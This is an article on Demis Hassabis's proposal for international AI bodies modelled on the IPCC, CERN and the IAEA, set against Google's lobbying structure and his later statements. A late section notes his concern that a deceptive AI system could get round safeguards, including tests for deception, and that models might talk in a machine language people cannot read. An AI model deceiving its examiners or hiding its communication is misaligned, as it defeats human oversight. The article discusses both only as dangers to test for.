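# Demis Hassabis's proposal for AI counterparts of the IPCC, CERN and the IAEA, and Google's policy record

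## Hassabis, Google DeepMind and the three institutions he named

Demis Hassabis is a British artificial intelligence (AI) researcher and a co-founder of the laboratory now called Google DeepMind. In October 2023, when he was its chief executive, he suggested in a newspaper interview that international oversight of AI could follow three existing bodies: the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research; CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva; and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material. Google, which owns the laboratory, presents its own positions on AI rules to governments through written submissions, testimony and lobbying. Comparing the proposal with the company's record requires knowing which decisions at Google were Hassabis's to make and what the three bodies do.

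### Career and offices

Hassabis grew up in London, played competitive chess as a boy, studied computer science at Cambridge and earned a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London in 2009. A year later he founded DeepMind with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Google bought the company in 2014, and for the next nine years it worked alongside another Google research group, Google Brain. For part of that time, DeepMind's founders tried to win more independence from Google.

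Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain in 2023. It announced that Hassabis, as chief executive of the combined unit, would lead the development of its "most capable and responsible general AI systems", and that this research would power the company's next products. He was then responsible for Gemini, the family of models with which Google competes against OpenAI and Anthropic. So when he made his proposal, he was running one of the laboratories that a monitoring agency would have to inspect.

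In 2024 Hassabis shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry with his colleague John Jumper and the American biochemist David Baker. He and Jumper had led the work on AlphaFold, a system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence.

Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind on 5 August 2026 and became its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced the reorganisation the same day in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over daily operations as a senior vice president. He reports to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, and does not hold the title of chief executive himself, as Nolan (2026) pointed out in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*.

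Hassabis told staff that he wanted "time and space to focus on the big picture". According to 9to5Google's *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role* (2026), he will keep working with Pichai on "strategic and global AGI matters", advise Kavukcuoglu, and stay on as chief executive of Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported the move alongside the loss of several senior researchers to competitors and a months-long delay to a flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro. The two accounts are compatible, and the memos alone cannot show which factors mattered more. The date matters more than the motive for the history of his proposal, because Hassabis published his plan for a US-led standards body in July 2026, the month before the change. He therefore made every statement up to and including that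 plan as head of the unit.

AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, and people use the term loosely. Cyprus Mail's *Google AI shake up puts Greek Cypriot Hassabis in top science role* (2026) described it as intelligence comparable to that of humans across a broad range of tasks. Hassabis uses a stricter definition, a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. A system that did most office work well but could not keep learning from experience might meet the newspaper's definition but would not meet his. So his August memo was using the stricter meaning when it called AGI "close at hand".

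A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so it can lose that status within a year when newer models surpass it. Legislators need a more fixed threshold and have usually based it on the computing power used in training. Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

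### Who speaks for Google to governments

As chief executive of Google DeepMind, Hassabis directed research and the building of models, while another department handled Google's dealings with governments. According to Google's *Transparency*, a web page last updated in February 2026, Karan Bhatia, the global head of government affairs and public policy, oversees this work in the United States. He works directly with Kent Walker, who reports to Google's chief executive. A committee of independent board directors reviews the lobbying once a year. The page describes no role for Google DeepMind in this work.

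The department has 450 people based in more than 50 countries, according to the World Economic Forum's undated profile *Karan Bhatia*, which describes Bhatia as the principal adviser on policy to the chief executive and the board. In January 2026, John Connell, previously chief of staff to the Republican senator Todd Young, became the department's head for the United States and Canada, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Taps Senate GOP Aide to Run US, Canada Government Affairs* (2026). Google's *Featured authors*, a more recent list of the company's leaders, gives Walker's title as president of global affairs for Google and Alphabet.

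The filings fit this chart. When the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI Action Plan in March 2025, the company submitted *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) under Google's name. DeepMind appears in the first footnote, which cites an article about its Nobel Prize to support the point that AI is already speeding up science. Walker was the executive who presented the response to the public, according to *Google suggests policy reforms to secure U.S. as AI powerhouse* (2025). That October, Erickson (2025) shared *Written Testimony* with the Senate Commerce Committee on behalf of Google, as a vice president of government affairs and public policy.

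Hassabis's and Walker's reporting lines therefore met only at Pichai. Hassabis could give his own views on oversight in an interview, within the limits a senior executive observes, but he had no formal power to add them to a Google filing or remove a sentence that contradicted them. Reporting lines are weak evidence of influence, because they don't show how often the policy staff consulted him or whether he tried to change their positions.

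Around the start of September 2026, Google was about to move some 90 people who assess the risks and social effects of AI out of Google DeepMind and into global affairs, the division that handles lobbying. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* cited a report by the *Wall Street Journal*, which had seen an internal email and message board discussions. The team's work included testing models for nuclear, biological and chemical dangers. Some members feared losing their research independence and their access to the developers of Gemini, and Google refused requests to transfer to research teams that were staying. The company said that bringing its responsibility teams together would strengthen their ability to inform the safety of its models.

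### The three institutions

The bodies that Hassabis named differ in size, in legal basis and in what they can ask of a state.

| | IPCC | CERN | IAEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began | 1988, by decision of two UN bodies | 1954, under a treaty | 1957, under a treaty |
| Members | 195 governments by its own count | 25 states | about 180 states |
| Yearly funds | around 10 million Swiss francs, from voluntary contributions | around 1.2 billion Swiss francs, from member states' dues | somewhat over 400 million euros in the regular budget, plus voluntary contributions |
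| Power over states | none | can require dues from its members | can inspect where a state has accepted safeguards, and report breaches to the UN Security Council |

#### The IPCC

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the IPCC to tell governments what is known about climate change. Under its governing principles, the panel assesses scientific, technical and socio-economic literature, and its reports must stay neutral on policy. It does not run experiments or collect its own climate measurements.

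An assessment takes years and begins with member governments agreeing an outline. They and observer organisations nominate experts, and the panel's elected Bureau of scientists picks the authors, who work unpaid. The authors write a draft for other experts to review, then a second draft for experts and governments, and must answer every comment. For the 2021 volume on the physical science, 234 authors from 66 countries cited more than 14,000 works and answered 78,007 comments. The whole sixth cycle, with three main volumes, three special reports and a synthesis, ran from 2015 to 2023. The small budget in the table understates the cost because it leaves out the authors' time, which their universities and institutes mostly pay for.

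Governments then "accept" the long report as a whole, which means that they find it comprehensive and balanced without having debated its text. They must "approve" the Summary for Policymakers line by line, in a meeting that usually lasts about a week and works by consensus. Authors attend and can refuse wording that the underlying chapters do not support. The main benefit of this procedure is that a government that has agreed to each sentence cannot easily disown the findings later. The drawback is that a few governments can have true but unwelcome material removed. In Berlin in April 2014, they removed from the summary on cutting emissions several figures that grouped countries by income. The same analysis stayed in the full report, which far fewer people read.

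IPCC reports do not oblige states to act, and a state can leave the process. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the panel.

#### CERN

Twelve European states signed the CERN convention in Paris in 1953, when none of them could easily afford on its own the kind of particle accelerators the United States was building. Slovenia became the twenty-fifth member in June 2025. Each state pays in proportion to its national income, so Germany, the largest contributor, covers about a fifth of the dues. Each state has one vote in the governing Council, regardless of how much it pays.

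The money buys shared machines. The largest, the Large Hadron Collider, is a 27-kilometre ring that collides protons at close to the speed of light. CERN employs fewer than 3,000 staff, who mostly build and run the accelerators. More than 10,000 visiting scientists, employed by universities and institutes in member and non-member states, design the experiments and analyse the results. Two groups of these scientists, working separately with different detectors, announced in July 2012 that they had found the Higgs boson, which theorists had predicted in 1964.

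Under the second article of its convention, CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. The main collider experiments also release their data, starting about five years after collecting them.

Countries can take part in CERN without being members. The United States has never been a member, yet it put $531 million into building the collider and its detectors, and American physicists form one of the largest national groups there. CERN can also exclude countries, and it ended its cooperation agreement with Russia in November 2024 over the invasion of Ukraine. It has no authority over physics done elsewhere, so a state or company could build a bigger accelerator without its permission.

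#### The IAEA

The IAEA's statute has given it two jobs from the start: to promote the peaceful use of atomic energy, and to ensure, so far as it can, that no one uses its help for military purposes. The second job grew much larger after 1970, when the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons came into force. The treaty requires every member without nuclear weapons to conclude a safeguards agreement with the agency covering all of that member's nuclear material.

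Safeguards are at bottom a form of bookkeeping. The state declares what material it has and where, and reports each change. For each accounting area the agency then works out the "material unaccounted for":

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB and PE are the physical inventories at the beginning and end of the period, X is what came in, and Y is what went out. Suppose a plant starts with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg, ships 190 kg and finds 508 kg at the final count. According to the books, the plant should have 510 kg, so 2 kg are unaccounted for. This need not mean theft. No plant measures perfectly, so inspectors ask whether measurement error can explain the gap. They also compare it with the "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which a state could make a bomb, which the agency puts at 8 kg for plutonium. Inspectors check the books by weighing and sampling material on site,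 and between visits they rely on seals and cameras.

Checking the nuclear material a state declares reveals little about material it has hidden. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while its declared facilities passed inspection. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, under which a state reports on more of its nuclear industry and lets inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice. The protocol is voluntary, and more than 140 states have brought it into force, compared with roughly 190 that have some kind of safeguards agreement. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including the United States and China, choose which civilian facilities to offer for inspection and exclude their weapons programmes.

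If inspectors find a breach, they report it to the director general, who takes it to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states. The Board can call on the state to remedy the breach, cut off the agency's assistance, and report the case to the Security Council. It cannot impose sanctions itself. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and reported it to the Council in February 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions that December. North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of 2002 and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the treaty. The Board reported it to the Council within weeks, but the Council did not impose broad sanctions until October 2006, five days after North Korea's first nuclear test.

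## The October 2023 proposal

Hassabis named the three bodies in an interview that the *Guardian* published on 24 October 2023. Eight days later the British government opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, which he attended along with other heads of AI companies and ministers from the United States, China and elsewhere.

### The interview

DailyAI's *DeepMind’s CEO draws comparison between AI risks and the climate crisis* (2023) quotes Hassabis as saying that governments should "start with something like the IPCC", a scientific agreement that produces reports, and "build up from there". He was less confident about each later step. He wanted an international counterpart of CERN "eventually", to do research on AI safety. The last step, which he hedged with both "maybe" and "one day", was a body like the IAEA that "actually audits these things", the only one of the three that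 could have checked a company like his own.

Some coverage made the proposal sound stricter than it was. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis* reported that Hassabis wanted a body like the IPCC and CERN "for the regulation of AI", but neither organisation regulates anyone. If governments had adopted only the counterparts of those two, AI developers would have had no new legal duties.

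Hassabis used climate change to argue for urgency. Countries had taken too long to coordinate a response to it, he said, and "we can't afford the same delay with AI". The comparison fits poorly with his proposal to start with a body like the IPCC, because the IPCC had been reporting to governments for most of the period in which they responded too slowly. By February 2025 he was drawing a gloomier lesson from climate change, citing it in an interview for Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025) as an example of how hard it is for the world to agree on rules.

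He also told the *Guardian* that none of the existing analogies was "directly applicable" to AI. The fairest reading is therefore that he was naming three jobs (assessing evidence, doing research and inspecting) and pointing to a body that does each. Showing that AI differs from plutonium does not refute such a proposal, but his caveat leaves unclear which features of the three bodies he wanted to copy.

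### The case for starting with a panel

Hassabis did not defend the order he proposed at any length, but there is a good case for it. States are unlikely to accept limits on a technology while their own experts disagree about whether it is dangerous, and in 2023 experts disagreed about a great deal, including whether advanced AI could cause human extinction. A government can join a panel that reports on the evidence without opening a laboratory to foreigners or agreeing to binding rules, so rival states can take part. If they come to agree on the risks, they have a reason to negotiate rules.

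The case for putting research before auditing is that a joint research effort could have given auditors better measures to use. An IAEA inspector who finds plutonium missing can compare the amount with a fixed threshold. In October 2023 there was no agreed test of whether a language model could help someone make a biological weapon, and no agreed score above which its developer had to stop. Auditors would have had to rely on the company's own tests, or on a rough substitute such as the amount of computing power used in training.

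The main argument against the order is that it could take too long. A single IPCC cycle outlasts several generations of frontier models. If each body had to wait for the one before it to finish, inspectors would arrive long after the systems they were meant to check had gone into use. But "build up from there" does not have to mean waiting, since a panel could go on reporting while research began. Hassabis gave no dates and named no event that should trigger the next step, so his words fit either a quick build-up or a very slow one.

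Hassabis's reasons for rejecting a pause make it harder to explain why his proposal leaves auditing until late. In March 2023 he declined to sign an open letter calling for a six-month halt to training the most powerful models. He later explained that a pause would need the whole world to stop, including China, and asked who would have monitored it. By that reasoning, monitoring has to exist before any agreement to slow down can work, so a government that wanted to keep that option open would start building the monitoring agency early.

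### What he left open

Hassabis did not say which countries would belong to the three bodies, who would pay for them, or whether they would be created by treaty, as CERN and the IAEA were, or by a looser agreement. The most important of these open questions is whether China would be a member. A group of allied states could produce useful safety research without China, but a monitoring agency without China would leave one of the two leading AI powers uninspected, and the other would then have little reason to let inspectors in.

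"These things" is also vague. An auditor could examine models, the companies that build them or the data centres where they are trained, and each requires different access. Inspecting a data centre can show how much computing power a developer has used. Judging what a model can do requires access to the model itself and, for some purposes, to its weights, the learned numbers that would let anyone who copied them run the model. Hassabis named no penalty for a developer that failed an audit or a state that refused one.

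A newspaper interview has little room for such detail, but researchers at Hassabis's laboratory had discussed many of these questions in print three months earlier.

### The Google DeepMind paper of July 2023

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart et al., 2023) examined what international bodies for AI could do. Three of its eleven authors worked at Google DeepMind. The others included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, and Miles Brundage of OpenAI. Hassabis was not an author. The acknowledgements thank Kent Walker, the executive in charge of Google's dealings with governments, for discussion and input, so he knew something of these ideas before Hassabis gave his interview.

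"International Institutions for Advanced AI" lists eight functions that might need to be carried out internationally. Four concern research and access: safety research, building agreement on risks and opportunities, developing frontier AI, and distributing it. The other four concern rules: setting standards, helping states apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips. The paper then groups these functions into four model institutions, which could be new bodies or extensions of existing ones.

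| Institution | What it would do | Bodies that Ho and colleagues compare it with | Closest part of Hassabis's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build expert agreement on risks and opportunities | IPCC; its counterpart for biodiversity; the panel that assesses damage to the ozone layer | Scientific panel |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help states apply them, possibly monitor compliance | International Civil Aviation Organization; Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering; IAEA | Monitoring agency, for compliance only |
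| Frontier AI Collaborative | Buy or develop advanced AI and widen access to it | Gavi, which funds vaccines in poorer countries; the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank | None in October 2023 |
| AI Safety Project | Carry out technical safety research on a large scale | CERN; ITER, the international fusion experiment | Joint research effort |

Ho and colleagues were less confident about a scientific panel than Hassabis sounded. The IPCC could draw on a large body of climate research, but there was little research on the risks of advanced AI. A Commission might therefore have to encourage research before it could summarise it, for example by holding conferences and publishing research agendas. They also worried that if governments nominated the experts, as they do for the IPCC, national interests could influence the work because there was no mature discipline to protect it. They thought the aim worthwhile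 in most circumstances, but suggested that smaller and less formal advisory panels might cope better with the pace of change.

They wrote most about the Governance Organization, and supplied much of the detail that Hassabis had left out. In the lightest form of monitoring, states report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. The aviation and money-laundering bodies go further and check whether each country has adopted and enforced proper rules. Inspections of large data centres would come closest to IAEA safeguards, but they expected agreement to become harder as monitoring became more intrusive. States might fear that inspectors would pass secrets to their rivals, or that other members would cheat. However, training an advanced model takes so much computing power that a large project is difficult to hide.

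The paper also suggests that states could impose sanctions by refusing AI imports from countries the organisation had not certified, just as they close their airspace to flights from countries that lack aviation certification. Access to advanced models or computing power could reward countries for joining. These measures do not require a Security Council vote, but they depend on the main markets acting together and on keeping the standard current, since last year's frontier models are already outdated and widely available.

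The AI Safety Project is the closest match to the version of CERN that Hassabis described in October. Its main difficulty is that its researchers would need access to the best models, whose owners would fear theft or imitation. Ho and colleagues proposed sorting the work by how much access it needs. Outsiders can develop many tests of dangerous behaviour by sending a model questions and reading its answers. Studying a model's internal workings requires its weights, but older and less sensitive models may be good enough for that. Ho and colleagues also worried that a central project would draw safety researchers away from the companies, where they can see how the systems are made. As head of Google DeepMind, Hassabis was in a position to ease the access problem, but he did not say whether the company would open its models to such a project.

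The Frontier AI Collaborative faced two problems. Many poorer countries lack the infrastructure and training to benefit from access alone, and wide distribution could spread dangerous capabilities.

Hassabis went straight from research to auditing and named nobody to write the rules that auditors would apply, which is the first task of the paper's Governance Organization. The paper also doesn't put its institutions in any order, and its authors saw the Commission and the Safety Project as an obvious pair that one institution could combine. Hassabis added the sequence himself, but none of his three parts was new. The earlier proposals cited in the paper include Nicolas Miailhe's 2018 call for an intergovernmental panel on AI and a 2023 call by Sam Altman and two OpenAI colleagues for an international governance body.

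In *Exploring institutions for global AI governance*, a post on the laboratory's website, Ho (2023) gave much the same warning as Hassabis would in October. Ho wrote that analogies could be "a useful start", but that AI would be unlike aviation, particle physics or nuclear technology.

### A panel with no next step

Others were promoting an AI counterpart of the IPCC by itself that month. Five days before the *Guardian* interview, Suleyman and Schmidt (2023) proposed an International Panel on AI Safety in a *Financial Times* article, *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC*. Suleyman, Hassabis's co-founder at DeepMind, now ran a competitor, Inflection AI. Eric Schmidt was a former chief executive of Google. They argued that lawmakers did not understand what AI was or how fast it was developing, and should learn this before they "charge head first into over-regulating".

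On 27 October, Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023) published a fuller version, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*. The seven authors now included Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. Their panel would regularly assess what AI systems could do, what risks they posed and when to expect technical milestones. It would stay out of regulation and policymaking, and would protect companies' intellectual property so that they felt able to share detailed information.

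The plan departs from the IPCC in two ways. Governments approve the climate panel's summaries line by line, but Suleyman and Schmidt wanted computer scientists in charge and diplomats kept out. That would make the reports faster to produce and harder to water down, but a government that had not approved the text could more easily ignore it. The second difference is that the IPCC works from published research, while companies hold much of the information an AI panel would need. Suleyman and Schmidt hoped that firms would report to a trusted body even before any law required it. If firms refused, the panel would have to rely on public information. The October proposal listed long-term funding and broad international support as matters for further discussion.

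Hassabis saw a panel as a first step that might eventually lead to audits. Suleyman and colleagues said only that their proposed panel could "pave the way for further cooperation". A panel can therefore serve both people who want binding rules and people who want to delay them, so it is hard to tell from a company's support for a panel which of these it wants. Critics were already accusing the heads of the big laboratories of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules shaped to suit the companies they bind.

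The panel was also the first part of the proposal governments took up. At the end of the Bletchley summit, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that like-minded governments had agreed to set up an international advisory panel modelled on the IPCC. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake* attacked the plan.

### Where the CERN idea came from

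The research effort that Hassabis described to the *Guardian* would have studied how to make AI safe. He has since described a much larger one as his original ideal. In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published in June, he said that with a magic wand he would have built AGI itself in a research facility, "perhaps like a CERN". The best scientists would have criticised each other's ideas and tested each step before taking the next. AGI might have taken ten years longer. In the meantime, he said, the public would have benefited from systems such as AlphaFold, which do one job and carry less risk.

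He had told the interviewer Cleo Abram much the same that spring, according to a transcript on Versolexis, though he put the delay at "maybe a decade or even two". He said he had seen things this way when he started out, 20 or 30 years before. In his account, the plan was disrupted because language turned out to be easier for machines than he and his colleagues had expected. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, AI was a commercial product that companies could improve by spending more on engineering and computing.

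These are Hassabis's recollections, given while explaining why he ended up in a race he says he never wanted. A statement he made in 2022, before ChatGPT, partly supports them. Hannah Fry asked him on *DeepMind*, the laboratory's own podcast, whether the laboratory might have a responsibility to pause at some point. "Potentially", he answered. He imagined halting development as AGI came near and bringing together the world's best scientists and mathematicians, like the superheroes in the *Avengers* films, to work out how the systems behaved and, if possible, prove it. His answer included the slow pace and the gathering of experts, but not a facility owned by many governments, and the pause would come only near the end of development.

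In 2010 Hassabis started a private company, which he pitched to venture capitalists with a two-step plan to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. His ideal of a CERN-sized project may still have been sincere, since no group of governments was likely to pay for one on the word of a start-up with a couple of million dollars when few people took AGI seriously. But when he described the ideal at Stanford and to Abram, he did not mention ever trying to persuade a government to build such a project.

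A CERN for AI safety would have asked Google for access to its models and perhaps some of its researchers, but Google could have kept building Gemini. A CERN for AGI would instead have taken over the job of building AGI, which Google had given Hassabis six months before the *Guardian* interview.

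## What he said from 2024 to June 2026

After the *Guardian* interview, Hassabis kept calling for international cooperation on AI, but he rarely mentioned the three institutions. In ten interviews and talks between early 2024 and June 2026, he never named more than one of them at a time. He named a joint research effort most often, and never mentioned the scientific panel he had wanted governments to start with.

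### Ten interviews and talks

Two interviewers asked Hassabis directly for a plan. In early 2024, in an interview titled *Demis Hassabis*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked what the governance of superhuman AI should look like "concretely". In April 2026, according to a transcript on Versolexis, Harry Stebbings, host of the podcast 20VC, asked what he would do with a magic wand that worked only on AI safety.

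Most of the other interviewers raised the subject indirectly. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military*, an interview for *TIME*, Perrigo (2025) asked Hassabis what kept him up at night. In WIRED's *Demis Hassabis On The Future of Work in the Age of AI* (2025), Steven Levy asked whether he still wanted regulation now that the American government seemed more interested in speed. At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked whether he would support a pause if every other big AI company was willing. A blog post, *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), reproduces his answer from Robert Wright's newsletter. Cleo Abram asked what the world had gained and lost when ChatGPT turned AI into a commercial race.

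The table includes interviews and talks in which Hassabis discussed how the world should govern AI or share the work of building it, if a recording, transcript or news report gives his own answer. He "named" an institution if he compared a body he wanted with the IPCC, CERN or the IAEA, or described an international body that would do the same job. Bodies he wished for in an ideal world count. If he asked only for standards, rules or talks, the entry is "cooperation only".

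| Date | Occasion | What he named | Caveat he added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Podcast interview with Patel | Cooperation only | Discussion at UN level "if possible" |
| August 2024 | Google DeepMind's own podcast | Joint research effort | Only for the last years before AGI; governments should first update existing rules for sectors such as health |
| February 2025 | Interview with Axios at the Paris AI summit | Cooperation only | Countries seemed to be cooperating less |
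| April 2025 | *TIME* interview with Perrigo | Cooperation only | Society might not be ready for AGI |
| 2 June 2025 | South by Southwest festival, London | Cooperation only | Geopolitics made it "quite difficult" |
| June 2025 | Interview with WIRED | Cooperation only | International rules looked hard to achieve |
| January 2026 | Bloomberg interview, Davos | Joint research effort | The whole world would have to agree on at least minimum standards |
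| About March 2026 | Interview with Cleo Abram | Joint research effort | This was his ideal; companies and countries were now in a race |
| April 2026 | 20VC podcast | Monitoring agency | "Maybe"; the international system was badly fragmented |
| June 2026 | Conversation at Stanford | Joint research effort | It would have needed a magic wand and perhaps ten more years |

Hassabis called only for cooperation on five occasions, named a joint research effort on four and named a monitoring agency on one. He did not name a scientific panel in any of these statements. In all four statements from 2025 he called only for cooperation, while in all four from 2026 he named an institution. The Abram interview is undated, but in it he said that AlphaGo's March 2016 match against Lee Sedol was "almost exactly 10 years ago".

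He was answering ten different questions, on topics such as a pause, so leaving something out does not show that he had changed his mind about it. *TIME* condensed its interview, and Axios printed a selection of quotations, so either may have dropped a remark about institutions. The 2025 statements all date from February to June, so the table does not cover the second half of that year. It also omits an April 2026 interview with the *Economist* and his remarks at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, where *Silicon Valley has no monopoly on AI brainpower* (Ahmed, 2026) places him on 19 February 2026. His public remarks are also weak evidence of what he was telling ministers in private.

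A few months after the October proposal, Patel asked Hassabis a question that gave him an open invitation to repeat it. Hassabis answered that AI was too important for one company or industry to govern, and that civil society, universities and governments should all take part, but he did not suggest a body to bring them together. His silence about the proposal means more here than in the other cases because the question invited him to raise it.

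The counting rule excludes two other reports. Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* summarised a Davos session at which Hassabis and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both stressed international cooperation on safety standards, but it merges the two men's views. NDTV's *Google DeepMind CEO On What Keeps Him Up At Night* (2025) quoted Hassabis as saying in February 2025 that he wanted a CERN for AGI, an institute like the IAEA to watch for unsafe projects, and a "technical UN" above them. NDTV published the quotation two months later without saying where it came from. If it is accurate, Hassabis made his fullest proposal since October 2023 in the same month as the Axios interview, and the table makes him look vaguer in 2025 than he was.

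### The missing panel

Hassabis may have stopped mentioning the scientific panel simply because governments were already building one, which gave him less reason to keep asking. The panel that grew out of the Bletchley summit published its first full report in January 2025, with Yoshua Bengio as chair, and the UN General Assembly set up another scientific panel on AI that August. Hassabis told Patel that the summit had been "a big success" in starting an international dialogue.

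Hassabis did not say in any of the ten statements that the panel was under way and that a joint research effort like CERN should follow, although that was the order he had proposed. He might have said so if he had stopped mentioning the panel because he considered it finished.

An IPCC-style panel may also have seemed too slow. In April 2025 Hassabis thought AGI was perhaps five to ten years away. A year later he told Stebbings there was "a very good chance" of it within five years, and by May 2026 he was saying four years or even sooner, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026). If an AI panel took eight years over an assessment, as the IPCC last did, AGI might arrive first. Hassabis did not make this argument himself, and he told Stebbings that his forecast had hardly changed since 2010, when he and Shane Legg expected AGI to take about 20 years.

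Instead, he praised AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. On Google DeepMind's podcast in August 2024, he said it was good that governments were setting them up before the stakes became very high. He also said the field lacked good tests for dangerous capabilities. An institute can help fill that gap by running experiments on a model, whereas a panel would have to wait for others to run them. Hassabis's turn towards testing is therefore a sensible response to the state of the evidence, whether or not he meant it to replace the panel.

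### What he meant by CERN

In October 2023 Hassabis wanted a counterpart of CERN to do research on AI safety. Whenever he mentioned CERN after that, he was talking about developing AGI itself. On the August 2024 podcast he said a CERN-like project was still the best path for the final few years of work on AGI, because it would make that work safer.

Hassabis had the idea of gathering the best scientists near the end at least as early as his 2022 remark about the *Avengers*, so he may not have changed his plan between 2023 and 2024. The version he gave the *Guardian* is the exception. He may have thought that governments would accept a safety laboratory more easily a week before Bletchley, or he may have compressed the idea for a newspaper. Nothing he has said since shows which explanation is right. The two versions also share a purpose, since he wanted the joint project so that scientists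 could understand each step before taking the next.

At Davos he said that the world's best minds would "do the final steps" together, and that philosophers, social scientists and economists would help work out what people wanted from the technology. CERN has no equivalent of that second task, because physicists can look for a particle without first settling what society wants from it. Hassabis seems to have borrowed CERN's pooling of talent and careful scientific method, and added a public debate about aims.

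Open publication was one of Hassabis's worries about AGI, so he probably did not mean to borrow CERN's openness. He told Patel that nobody had given him a compelling answer to how open-source developers would stop criminals or hostile states from repurposing their models. He thought that within three to five years laboratories would want air gaps, meaning computers with no physical connection to outside networks. On the August 2024 podcast he suggested that developers might openly release only models that were about a year behind the frontier. A joint AGI project run this way would share its work among its members and keep much of it from everyone else.

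If a project starts only with the "final steps", someone must also decide when those steps have begun. Until then the companies would go on competing, and the one in the lead would have the most to lose by joining. In June 2025 Levy asked Hassabis whether the laboratories might reach a point where they had to stop. He replied that the heads of the main Western laboratories all knew one another and talked regularly, but that they might not have the right definitions for agreeing on when that point had come. He added that the systems of the day posed no existential risk.

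Nine months or so later, he told Abram that the latter stages of building AGI were the ones "which we're in now". By that description it was time for the joint project, but he told her that this was how things would have gone in his ideal world, and that as a "pragmatic engineer" he had to deal with the world as it was. According to the transcript on Versolexis, he did ask for a smaller step, cooperation on safety among the leading laboratories, with the safety institutes and universities involved. At Stanford in June he again spoke of the joint project as something that would take a magic wand. He had recommended it in 2024 as the best path, but by the spring of 2026 he mostly described it as something that had not happened.

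Hassabis's position in the Davos interview was between those two. When Chang asked whether he would advocate a pause if everyone else agreed, he said "I think so" and went on to describe the CERN idea. He said he did not expect a pause to happen because it would be "no use" for one company, one country or even the whole West to stop unless the rest of the world agreed to at least some minimum standards.

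Some people who worry about AI risk welcomed Hassabis's answer as a new commitment, although Wright thought it was an easy thing to say. It was close to Hassabis's position in 2023, when he objected to a six-month halt because the whole world would have to join. Chang removed that objection by assuming that the other big companies would take part, and Hassabis answered on that basis. He did not say who would monitor a pause, which had also been unresolved in 2023.

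### An agency fed by national institutes

Hassabis proposed a monitoring agency again in April 2026, when Stebbings asked what he would do with a magic wand to put AI safety into practice. He asked for an international body "maybe similar to the atomic agency". In October 2023 he had listed such a body last of the three and expected it "one day". This time he asked for it first, though a question about putting AI safety into practice is more likely to lead to an answer about inspection than one about research.

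He also explained how it might work, which he had not done for the *Guardian*:

1. Researchers would help to decide which properties to test for, with universities and civil society also taking part.
2. Safety institutes in the leading countries, staffed by good researchers, would test and audit models against those benchmarks.
3. The institutes would feed into the international body.
4. Models that met the standard would get a certificate, which he compared to a kitemark, the British quality mark for tested products. Companies and consumers could then build on a certified model with some confidence.

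This arrangement is looser than the IAEA's because national bodies, not international inspectors, would do the technical work. A government might find that easier to accept, since its own staff would handle its companies' secrets. But other countries would have to trust those staff. The United States, for example, would need some reason to believe a Chinese institute that had passed a Chinese model, and vice versa. An international body could check how well each institute did its job, as the aviation organisation that Ho and colleagues describe checks national regulators. Hassabis did not say whether his proposed body would have that power.

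He gave two examples of what to test for. The first was deception, which in August 2024 he had already called the most important emerging danger, because a system able to deceive could get around other safeguards, including the tests meant to detect deception. He said that nobody should build systems "capable of deception", but that wording is too strict to use as a standard, since any model that can write a convincing lie for a character in a novel is capable of deception in some sense. A workable test would have to be narrower, such as checking whether a model misleads its users or examiners without being told to.

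His second example is easier to turn into a rule. He did not want language models to communicate in a machine language that people could not read, and inspectors could check for that by looking at what a model writes. He thought most of the leading laboratories would agree to avoid such a language.

Customers could use a certificate to identify models that had passed, but certification alone would not keep a failed model off the market. It would also do little about a model that a company used only inside its own laboratory. Hassabis may have intended certification to be compulsory, since he said that the final arbiter had "got to be government" and spoke of minimum standards for all the leading developers. However, he did not say that it would be compulsory, and he did not propose a penalty.

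### From proposal to regret

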